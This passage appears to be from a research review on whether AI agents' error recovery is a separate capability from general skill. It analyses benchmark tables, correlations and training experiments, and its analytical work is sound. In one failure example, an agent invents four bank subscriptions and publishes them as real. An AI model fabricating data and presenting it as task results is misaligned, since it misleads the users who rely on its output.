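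The "RECOVERY" score in *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model offers useful extra advice after finishing a task, and has nothing to do with errors. Its mean correlation with six standard benchmarks is only 0.51, while those benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average.

For long tasks, the closest evidence compares runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,035 runs in which an agent had left the right path, matching them by task, when the agent left the path and how much it had already done. Agents that returned to the path within three decisions completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those that did not. In a separate analysis that also controlled for the model, the gap was 10.2 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 14.4).

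Even for the same model, runs that recover from errors are more likely to finish the task, although this may be partly because their errors were easier to fix. This doesn't show that an agent with a high recovery score on short tasks will do better on long ones than expected from its clean success rate, and there seems to be no published test of that.

### Noticing, locating and repairing in OS-RecoveryEval

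The most detailed comparison of clean success and recovery comes from OS-RecoveryEval, a benchmark that some papers cite as CUA-Recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes how the researchers built it. Six agents attempted 184 tasks in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications, such as a bank, an email inbox and a calendar. The researchers kept a failure only if the agent had failed the task in all three clean runs. This left 619 failures.

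In one of these failures, the agent had to find every recurring charge in a bank account, list the most expensive ones in a memo and post about them. At step 14 it left the bank without opening any of the seven automatic payments. It then invented four subscriptions, saved them in the memo and published them at step 64.

The researchers built error states from these failures much as Bu and colleagues did for GUI-RobustEval, but handed over 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the decisive error. This produced 2,250 error states, and each agent continued from its own. It did so three times per state:

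- No hint: the agent continues the task.
- Notified: a message says that an earlier step contains an error.
- Located: the message also gives the step, the application and the type of error.

A run counts as a recovery only if it meets every requirement of the task. These are the results, averaged over all six depths:

| Agent | Clean success | Noticed the error, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, notified | Recovered, located |
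|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Agents seldom noticed errors without a hint, even though the researchers counted recognition at any point in the continuation. When agents did notice, they took an average of 9 to 42 steps after the error, depending on the agent. A language model judged whether each agent had noticed, and its judgments matched people's in 92.2% of 245 runs.

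Telling agents where the error was helped more than telling them only that there was one. Across all agents, there were 102 recoveries without hints. The notice added 43, and the location added 124. The reason is clearest in the 1,539 states where the error had spread beyond one application. No run from these states recovered unless the agent went back to the application where the error began, and agents did this in 33% of runs without a hint, 39% with the notice, and 93% with the location.

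However, only about one in ten of the runs that went back recovered, whichever hint the agent had received. The researchers conclude that repair is a major obstacle, but some of these agents may simply have been unable to do the task, since they had already failed it three times from a clean start.

Different hints helped with different kinds of error. These are the changes in recoveries when the agent took over directly after the error:

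- Execution errors, such as clicking the wrong thing, accounted for 33 of the 48 recoveries without a hint. Neither hint changed that number.
- Perception errors, such as misreading a detail on the screen, accounted for 13 of the 15 recoveries that the notice added.
- Planning errors, such as using the wrong date range or making up data, accounted for 19 of the 23 further recoveries that the location added. Agents never recovered from one without a hint.

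Recovery without a hint also fell with depth, from 7.8% of states directly after the error to 2.0% at 20 steps and zero at 25. The researchers attribute the last drop largely to the error no longer being visible, since agents keep only their latest 20 screenshots. That is plausible, but there were only five recoveries at 20 steps. If the two depths were equally hard, all five would occur at 20 steps by chance about 6% of the time. The deeper states also come only from errors that had stayed hidden that long, so they contain a different mix of errors from the shallow ones.

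### What a correlation across six agents can establish

The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.89 between clean success and recovery without hints. The table is enough to check it. The two orders are the same except that Claude Opus 4.8 recovers slightly more often than GPT 5.5, and OpenCUA slightly more often than Qwen. Four agents are therefore one place out, and their squared differences in rank add up to 4:

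rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89

For noticing, only OpenCUA and Qwen change places, so the correlation is 0.94.

Two pairs of agents swap places between the clean-task ranking and the recovery ranking, but both swaps could easily be chance. GPT 5.5 recovered in 15 of 69 states and Claude in 33 of 139, while OpenCUA recovered in 3 of 683 and Qwen in 2 of 571. When agents were given the error's location, the two rankings matched exactly.

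With only six agents, the correlation of 0.89 between clean success and recovery has an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be much weaker. The agents also form two groups, one with clean success of 67–85% and the other with 5–18%. If the strong group always recovered more often than the weak group, but the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average 0.77 and would reach 0.89 or more a quarter of the time. The result therefore shows that strong agents recover more often than very weak ones, but it provides almost no evidence about agents of similar ability, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

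Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations across a small group of models can be misleading. Two measures of agent safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

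OS-RecoveryEval reports that clean success ranges from 5.1% to 85.0%, while noticing ranges only from 19.8% to 37.7%. This suggests that noticing improves slowly as general skill rises. It doesn't imply that the two are weakly linked, because two scores can be perfectly correlated even if one rises more slowly. The measurement scale doesn't explain the difference, since the range in log-odds is 4.7 for clean success and only 0.9 for noticing.

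Recovery rates range from 0.4% to 23.7%. That spread is about 4.5 in log-odds, nearly as wide as that of clean success, though it looks narrow in percentage points. The log-odds figure is rough because the lowest rate is based on only two recoveries. Still, these results don't support the idea that recovery as a whole barely improves with general skill.

### When each agent faces its own failures

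Each agent in OS-RecoveryEval continued from its own errors, which affects the comparison in opposite ways.

Stronger agents' failures were on harder tasks. GPT 5.5 never solved 27 of the 184 tasks and OpenCUA never solved 166, so at least 139 of the tasks OpenCUA never solved were ones GPT 5.5 solved at least once. A smaller share of the stronger agents' errors were execution errors, which are the easiest to fix. These made up 9.7% of the error states for the three strongest agents and 20.1% for the other three. Both differences would make the stronger agents' recovery rates look too low and hide part of any link between recovery and success on clean tasks.

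However, the selection rule makes recovery depend heavily on general skill. Every state comes from a task that the agent failed three times, and to recover, the agent must complete that task. An agent that solves 5% of tasks will complete very few of the rest, however good it is at repairing errors. This would strengthen the link between recovery and clean success. It should have much less effect on how often agents notice errors, since an agent can notice an error without finishing the task.

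Nobody knows which effect is larger. The researchers could find out by having every agent continue from every other agent's failures. This is technically possible because they already store the histories in a shared format. Running all six agents once on all 2,250 states would take 13,500 runs, twice as many as in the study.

### General ability in other benchmarks

Agents that do better on clean tasks may also recover better, because scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but the researchers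 kept two more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test was only 0.04.

It is less clear what the main factor represents. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that it is also related to release date. Across 96 model configurations scored on 12 benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. A group of agents whose models vary widely in age or size will therefore tend to show a strong general factor. Recovery could appear to be part of that factor even if agents of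 the same size and age differ a lot in how well they recover.

Zhu also shows that whether a capability appears separate can depend on how it is tested. Four of the benchmarks, which covered paid professional work or work with tools, did not form a factor of their own. Yet a three-factor model predicted their held-out scores better than a single average did, explaining 80.8% of the variation instead of 77.1%. With another family of prediction methods, the single average did better. A recovery score could similarly add a little useful information without being a separate capability.

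AI safety researchers have had the same argument about their own benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of several dozen models and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores followed capability closely. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

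OS-RecoveryEval's correlation of 0.89 would be high by that standard. But its clean and recovery scores come from the same tasks, software and grader, whereas Ren and colleagues measured capability on a separate set of benchmarks. A fairer comparison would correlate OS-RecoveryEval's recovery scores with clean success on other benchmarks.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Its recommendations include testing background skills separately and scoring each component of a composite ability on its own. For error recovery, that would mean separate scores for noticing the error, locating it, repairing it and finishing the task.

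### The case that recovery is a separate capability

The best evidence for a separate recovery capability is that agents' rankings sometimes change when they have to recover from errors. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest clean success of the four models compared but the lowest recovery rate, although it could have recovered by calling the tool again. In SWE-Residual, Qwen-3.8-Flash solved the fewest tasks from a clean start and the most from inherited work. The rankings also changed in Recovery-Bench. A single general skill can explain why all agents do worse after an error, but not easily why a better agent falls below a weaker one on the same tasks.

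Models also differ in recovery behaviour that barely affects task scores. GPT-5.5 passed two-thirds of its telecom runs but never corrected an error that GPT-6.1-sol corrected in half of its own. One desktop model's recovery rate improved only with training on recovery examples, which suggests that recovery isn't just general skill, since training on ordinary successes should then have helped as much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives broader support, finding that reliability doesn't rise uniformly with capability.

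The evidence for these changes in ranking is limited because each comes from a single test. Claude's low score in ToolMaze mostly disappeared when the prompt warned that tools might fail, so the score reflected a default habit more than a missing ability. Habits still matter to users, but a habit that one paragraph of instructions can change may not carry over to another benchmark.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) is a useful example of the stronger evidence that recovery research lacks. It tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation, and checked that the factor remained after controlling for reasoning ability.

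### The case that it is general skill on a harder test

One reason to doubt that recovery is a separate skill is that clean runs often contain the agent's own mistakes, so an agent needs some recovery skill to get a high clean success rate. Recovery also requires reading results carefully, planning and using tools, as ordinary tasks do. A perfect correlation between clean and recovery scores wouldn't make recovery unimportant, but it would mean that evaluators could measure it well enough with long, difficult tasks.

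The results across agents fit this view too. In OS-RecoveryEval, stronger agents recovered more often even though they faced harder tasks. When agents knew where the error was, their ranking on recovery exactly matched their ranking on clean success. In other benchmarks, a few agents rank differently on the two measures, but noise in the scores could explain this. ToolMaze found that recovery lags behind clean success as models grow, but this doesn't refute the view, because the finding rests on six models and a scale that exaggerates the gap.

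The main difficulty is that the agents being compared vary widely in general skill. General skill may explain why GPT 5.5 recovers more often than OpenCUA, but not why models released in the same month differ. Clean success can correlate very strongly with recovery across all models and still be a poor guide to recovery within the group a buyer is considering. Agents with similar clean scores differed considerably in recovery in ToolMaze and AgentPerturb.

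### The case that it is several abilities

A third possibility is that "recovery" covers several abilities that have little in common. Among the errors that agents fixed in OS-RecoveryEval, most execution errors required no hint, many perception errors required a notice that an error had occurred, and planning errors required the error's location. In UndoBench, success depended heavily on whether the fault occurred before or after the service made the change, and Sah and colleagues ask whether recovery is one capability or depends on the phase. Experience within a run also seems to help mainly with similar errors, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied did better on later errors of a type they had already fixed than on other types.

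A single recovery score may average abilities that are almost unrelated, as a single safety score would. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three abilities. One was strictness in refusing requests. Another, measured by a test of truthfulness and a test of responses to risky questions, had a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness.

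But most of this evidence compares the difficulty of errors rather than the abilities of agents. Planning errors may be harder to recover from than clicking errors for every agent, just as calculus is harder than arithmetic for every student, even if both kinds of recovery use the same ability. To show that recovery involves several abilities, a study would have to find that agents rank differently on different kinds of error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* gives the number of recoveries for each kind of error and for each agent, but doesn't break down each agent's recoveries by kind of error.

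*SecondChance* offers a small test because it reports results from several environments. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol had the highest rate of complete recovery in simulated customer service, at 34%, while Gemma-4-31B had the highest on scripted function calls. Gemma led GPT there by about two of 37 runs, which is weak evidence that their abilities differ.

The ranking of models changes more clearly with the stage of recovery being measured. In customer service with a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors but completed no recoveries, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected 8% and completed 5%. Correcting an error and finishing the task therefore seem to be partly different skills, though finishing may just reflect general capability.

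On current evidence, general skill probably explains most of the difference in recovery between very strong and very weak agents. Agents of similar skill still respond differently to particular errors, at least with a given prompt. There is little evidence for a single recovery ability that would carry over from desktop work to payments or programming.

### A test that could separate the three positions

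The positions make different predictions about the same data, so one well-designed study could tell them apart:

| Test across agents | One separate capability | General skill | Several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery scores from two settings, after accounting for clean success | Correlate | Do not correlate | Correlate mainly for the same kind of error |
| Success on long tasks, predicted from clean success and recovery | Better than from clean success alone | No better | Better with a separate score for each kind of error |

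The study would need at least two settings, with every agent continuing from the same error states in each. It would also need enough errors of each kind to score each kind separately. Some of the errors must be hard to recover from, because a test that nearly every agent passes can't rank them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that most models scored close to the maximum for handling faults.

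The long tasks should come from outside the recovery benchmarks. Zhu recommends an outside criterion like this when no existing benchmark is closely related to the new one, as is the case for recovery on most leaderboards.

Above all, it would need many more agents, about 48 for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4. With 19 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Several versions of one company's model would add less information than as many unrelated models, because they are likely to share behaviors as well as skills.

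## Whether training can change recovery without changing general skill

Correlations across agents can't show why recovery and general skill rise together, because strong models usually differ from weak ones in size, data and age. A training experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Recovery and general skill can be trained separately if one kind of data raises clean success but not recovery and another kind raises recovery but not clean success, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

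A separation in one direction is weaker evidence than a separation in both. Arithmetic practice may raise a student's arithmetic score and leave their calculus score at zero, but that could just mean calculus is harder. If other practice raised the calculus score and left the arithmetic score unchanged, difficulty alone could not explain both results.

An agent's clean runs contain natural errors, so better recovery should raise clean success too. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in half of its clean runs. It completes 80% of the runs without such an error and 10% of the runs with one, so its clean success rate is 45%. If training improved only its recovery, so that it completed 40% of the runs with a serious error, its clean success rate would rise to 60%. An evaluator who required clean success to stay the same would wrongly attribute this improvement to general skill.

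### The ReRail experiment

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* comes closest to the first half of this test. Its researchers built ReRail, a method for producing recovery examples:

1. A program chains OSWorld tasks together, so that the result of one becomes an input to the next, and records the correct value at every step.
2. Six agents attempt the chained tasks. The program turns their failures into error states, much as in OS-RecoveryEval but without human annotators.
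3. The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tries to recover from each state, with increasingly specific hints. If 24 attempts fail, the stronger GPT-5.6-Terra gets one.
4. The program keeps the first continuation that completes the task and deletes the hints.

This produced 8,577 recovery trajectories, 78.4% of which Qwen generated. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen on these trajectories and another on clean demonstrations with the same number of tokens. Each copy then continued, without hints, from the 571 error states that Qwen had produced in OS-RecoveryEval before this training. They also trained two more copies on altered versions of the recovery data.

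| Training data | Clean success | Noticed the error | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.35% (2 states) |
| Clean demonstrations | 13.8% | 22.2% | 0.35% (2) |
| Recovery trajectories | 24.5% | 31.9% | 10.33% (59) |
| Recovery, from unverified task chains | 17.2% | 23.8% | 12.96% (74) |
| Recovery, with the hints left in | 11.1% | 17.0% | 7.36% (42) |

Training on clean demonstrations raised clean success but left recovery unchanged. However, the model had only two recoveries before this training, so a small gain would be hard to detect. The demonstrations multiplied the odds of clean success by about 1.6, and the same improvement in recovery would have raised the count only from two to three. The same model also started near zero in *SecondChance*, where it corrected no errors from 38 customer-service checkpoints unless it had a repair plan.

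According to the published rates, untrained Qwen failed 167 of the 184 tasks in all three clean runs, and all the error states come from those 167 tasks. The copy trained on clean demonstrations succeeded in 76 of its 552 clean runs. At most 51 of these successes were on the other 17 tasks, so it succeeded in at least 25 of its 501 clean runs (5.0%) on the 167 hard ones. But when it took over directly after an error on those hard tasks, it recovered in at most 2 of 167 cases (1.2%).

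The same calculation for the copy trained on recovery gives a clean success rate of at least 16.8% on the hard tasks. That copy recovered from 16.2% of the states directly after an error, so the error seems to have lowered its success rate little or not at all. A general gain in skill would not easily explain why the drop after an error nearly disappeared with recovery training but not with the other kind. Practice at taking over half-finished work might explain it, since every recovery example begins partway through a task and the clean demonstrations presumably do not.

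Recovery training raised clean success by 15.3 points, over three times as much as clean demonstrations did, but the reason is harder to establish. Better recovery could explain the whole gain. If the model still made its old errors in the 91% of runs that it used to fail, but now recovered in 16% of those runs, clean success would rise by about 15 points. But the model could also have learned to do the tasks better, because finishing a task after fixing an error involves ordinary task steps. GPT-5.6-Terra supplied 21.6% of the recovery examples and may have passed on general skill. The description of the control does not identify the model that produced the clean demonstrations.

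Counting errors in the clean runs would help distinguish these explanations. A model that has become better at the tasks should make fewer errors, while one that has only become better at recovery should make as many as before and repair more of them.

The copy trained on unverified task chains recovered more often than the main one but had lower clean success. The researchers think it learned to redo earlier work whether or not anything was wrong. That habit helps in a test where every state contains an error but wastes effort elsewhere. The 15 extra recoveries could also be due to chance, because the gap is about 1.4 standard errors even if all the states are independent.

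#### Beating a stronger model on its own failures

The researchers also tested the recovery-trained model on 175 error states from Kimi-K3. It recovered from 26 (14.86%), while Kimi-K3 recovered from 21 (12.00%) despite its clean success rate of 66.9%. They present this as a much weaker model outperforming a stronger one at recovery.

The gap is only five states, or about 0.8 standard errors. Task selection also worked against Kimi, because every state came from a task that Kimi had failed three times, with no such filter for the trained model. A fairer comparison would also test Kimi on the trained model's failures. Untrained Qwen was not tested on Kimi's states, so it is unknown how much of the 14.86% came from training.

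### Changing a tenth of the training data

Bu and colleagues ran better-controlled comparisons with RoTS, their method for generating training data. RoTS builds a tree of runs for each task. It returns to points in successful runs where the agent is likely to go wrong and explores from there. It also returns to the error in each failed run and tries to recover, using advice from neighbouring branches.

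Each comparison uses the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 100,000 samples that each contain one step and its history. Recovery is the success rate on GUI-RobustEval, where every version of the model faces the same errors. Clean success is the success rate on OSWorld.

| Training data | Recovery | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| With exploration from fragile points | 14.4% | 19.6% |
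| With recovery from errors | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| With both | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third versions had almost the same clean success, but their recovery differed by 3.7 points. Both scores are well above zero, so a floor effect can't explain the difference. However, the version trained on recovery from errors was more consistent even on clean tasks, completing 12.1% of OSWorld tasks in all four runs, compared with 9.1% for the other. Bu and colleagues also give no margins of error for these scores, and with only 369 tasks, the true clean success rates could differ by a few points.

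A second set of comparisons is more revealing. Each mix contained 90% ordinary steps and 10% "reflection" steps, in which the agent responds to something that went wrong. The data came either from human demonstrations or from RoTS:

| Ordinary steps (90%) | Reflection steps (10%) | Recovery | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | RoTS | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| RoTS | RoTS | 22.1% | 21.4% |

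Replacing the reflection steps raised recovery by 8.0 points and clean success by 2.7, even though there was much less reflection data than ordinary data. Replacing the ordinary steps raised each score by 2.6. The contrast is about the same in log-odds. This is the best evidence from training that recovery includes something beyond general skill, but it is not a double dissociation, because no change of data raised clean success alone.

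Bu and colleagues also varied the share of reflection steps. Clean success peaked at 21.4% with a 10% share and fell to 14.8% with a 30% share, which was lower than with no reflection steps at all. They report only OSWorld scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether recovery fell too. If it kept rising while clean success fell, the two would have clearly separated in the second direction. If it also fell, the likelier explanation is that too much reflection makes the training worse overall.

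### Reinforcement learning that mainly helps after errors

Another way to handle the natural errors in clean runs is to judge single actions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing whole tasks and included no special recovery examples. They put both versions in identical situations, drew 16 actions from each, and compared the average quality of the actions.

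They did this in FrozenLake, a grid game where they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in DeepCoder-MT, a programming test where they ran the code from each step against unit tests. They created error states by inserting a wrong action just before the agent's turn.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
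| Error states where it chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, before and after training | 38.6% → 51.3% | 22.9% → 38.5% |
| Clean tasks solved at least once in eight runs, before and after | 61.6% → 72.4% | 48.3% → 59.0% |

Training improved what the model did after an error, but its choices in ordinary states became no better, and perhaps slightly worse. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the second half of a double dissociation. Success on clean runs still rose, which is expected if those runs contain errors that the model can now repair.

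Results under tight turn limits fit that explanation. With only a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, solving 28.7% of FrozenLake tasks compared with 30.3%, and 29.2% of DeepCoder-MT tasks compared with 34.0%. Repairing errors uses up turns, so a model that relies on repairs loses its advantage when turns run out.

The programming result can be interpreted another way, because a step that tests an idea may fail the unit tests and still help the agent later. The FrozenLake scores don't have this problem, but moving around a small grid is very different from updating customer records. The experiment shows that training can affect actions after errors differently from other actions. Because it has no second training method for comparison, it doesn't show that recovery examples are needed for this.

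### Recovery training that improves other things too

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for command-line work. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first demonstrated how to recover from Qwen's failed attempts. Then, during reinforcement learning, the software saved some of the states in which Qwen had failed and gave it 16 new attempts from each. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the resulting model solved 34.8% of tasks, compared with 28.0% after standard reinforcement learning and 20.2% for the original model.

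It also had a higher recovery rate for all five types of error that Xie and colleagues defined. However, each version faced its own errors, so the mix of errors may have changed. The model also improved at tasks that involve no damaged environment. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. That is a difference of only six of 30 questions, but it suggests the training taught more than recovery. There was no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of clean demonstration data.

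Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, come closer to changing one score without the other. Some of their training examples include an earlier mistake and its correction in the history. Removing these examples lowered one model's clean score from 90.9% to 89.2% and its score on altered tasks from 85.5% to 78.5%. A second model's clean score barely changed (76.5% to 76.1%), while its score on altered tasks fell from 72.8% to 65.3%.

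But the altered tasks test robustness to changes such as renamed tools, not recovery. Removing examples that only presented the same action in different formats lowered scores on those tasks by a similar amount or more. In the mistake examples, the error has already been corrected by the time the model acts, so it never practises repairing the error.

Robot studies suggest that the benefit of recovery data may depend on how well trained the model already is. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that recovery data raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. As general training continued, the base model closed most of the gap without this data, and the researchers dropped the method. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports that recovery training improved both task completion and recovery in a small model.

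Training on failed runs that don't show a repair doesn't seem to teach recovery. *LEAF* (2026) added robot runs labelled as failures while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The number of tasks one model completed within three attempts fell from 7 of 31 to 2, partly because the model saw fewer successful examples.

### What the software does for the model

A training experiment can attribute a change in recovery to the training only if the software around the model stays the same. Xu (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, holding the model's actions fixed and changing the software. Xu recorded 96 responses from two models to 24 cases, such as updating a support ticket, then replayed them with different versions of the runtime (the program that carries out the model's actions) while injecting crashes and lost replies.

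The full runtime records each action before sending it and uses idempotency keys to prevent repeats. After a crash, it queries the service to check whether the change went through. Xu counted a recovery when the system restarted and reached the correct final state without human help.

- The full runtime recovered in 300 of 300 trials. Without the action records and related functions, it recovered in 200 of 300.
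- In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full runtime caused no repeated changes. Each of three simpler versions caused them in 117.
- When the runtime could not ask the service what had happened, it still caused no repeated changes. But in all 100 trials where a crash followed a successful change, it could not tell whether the change had been made.

The model did not cause any of these differences, because it proposed the same actions each time. The results extend *UndoBench*'s finding that the retry method strongly affects recovery. They come from one person's software and 24 constructed cases, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. The safeguards also had drawbacks. The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, and it often left an action unresolved when it could not save its evidence of that action.

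When the runtime is fixed, an evaluator can credit the model with its choices. For example, if a payment times out, one model may look up the payment while another immediately sends it again. The evaluator can run both models with a basic runtime and with a full one to see how much their choices matter in each. With the full runtime, both may recover every time, which is good for users, but the evaluator learns nothing about the models from that result.

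ReRail's trained and untrained Qwen models used the same software, so software can't explain a difference in their results. Kimi ran in a different agent framework, which could have affected how it compared with Qwen. Software may also have limited what training could achieve. All the agents had access to only their latest 20 screenshots, and the trained model recovered in none of the 259 states that were 20 or more steps past the error. Testing it with a longer history would show whether these failures came from the model or the screenshot limit.

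Xie and colleagues tested their trained model in four agent frameworks. Its clean success rate was 6.7 to 14.6 points higher than the original model's, with the largest gain in the framework used for training. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to other frameworks, and some may depend on using the training framework. Xie and colleagues did not report recovery rates for each framework.

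### An experiment that would settle the question

The base model should complete perhaps half of its clean runs and recover from about 30% of errors, so that both scores have room to rise or fall. Researchers would train copies of it on the same tasks, with the same number of tokens and demonstrations from the same source:

- Clean runs from the start of the task.
- Recoveries from error states.
- Continuations from the same points, after someone has already repaired the error.

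The third group is the control that ReRail lacks. It gives the model practice at taking over and finishing a task, but not at noticing or repairing errors. If it improves recovery as much as the second group does, the benefit comes from practice at continuing a task.

Researchers should then test every copy on the same new tasks and error states, including some kinds of error that were absent from training. For example, they could train on misread details and wrong clicks, then test on wrong date ranges and lost confirmations. Improvement on the unfamiliar errors would suggest a broader recovery ability rather than habits specific to the trained errors. The test should also include handovers with no errors, to identify models that have only learned to redo everything.

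To separate recovery from general skill in both directions, clean training would have to improve work in error-free stretches without reducing the penalty for an error, and recovery training would have to reduce that penalty without improving error-free work. Short tasks that rarely provoke errors, or scores for single actions like those in FrozenLake, would measure error-free work better than overall clean success does.

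About 380 error states with three runs each would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two copies, under the same assumptions about variation as in the earlier example of matched-state tests. Each kind of training also needs several repeats, because training twice on the same data can produce different models. In Chen and Yuille's experiments, the success rate on one customer-service benchmark had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three repeats of one method.

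The comparison should also include a copy of the model without the extra training but with a good prompt. In ToolMaze, Claude improved after a warning, which suggests that some of what looks like a newly trained ability may be a habit that the right instruction would have produced.
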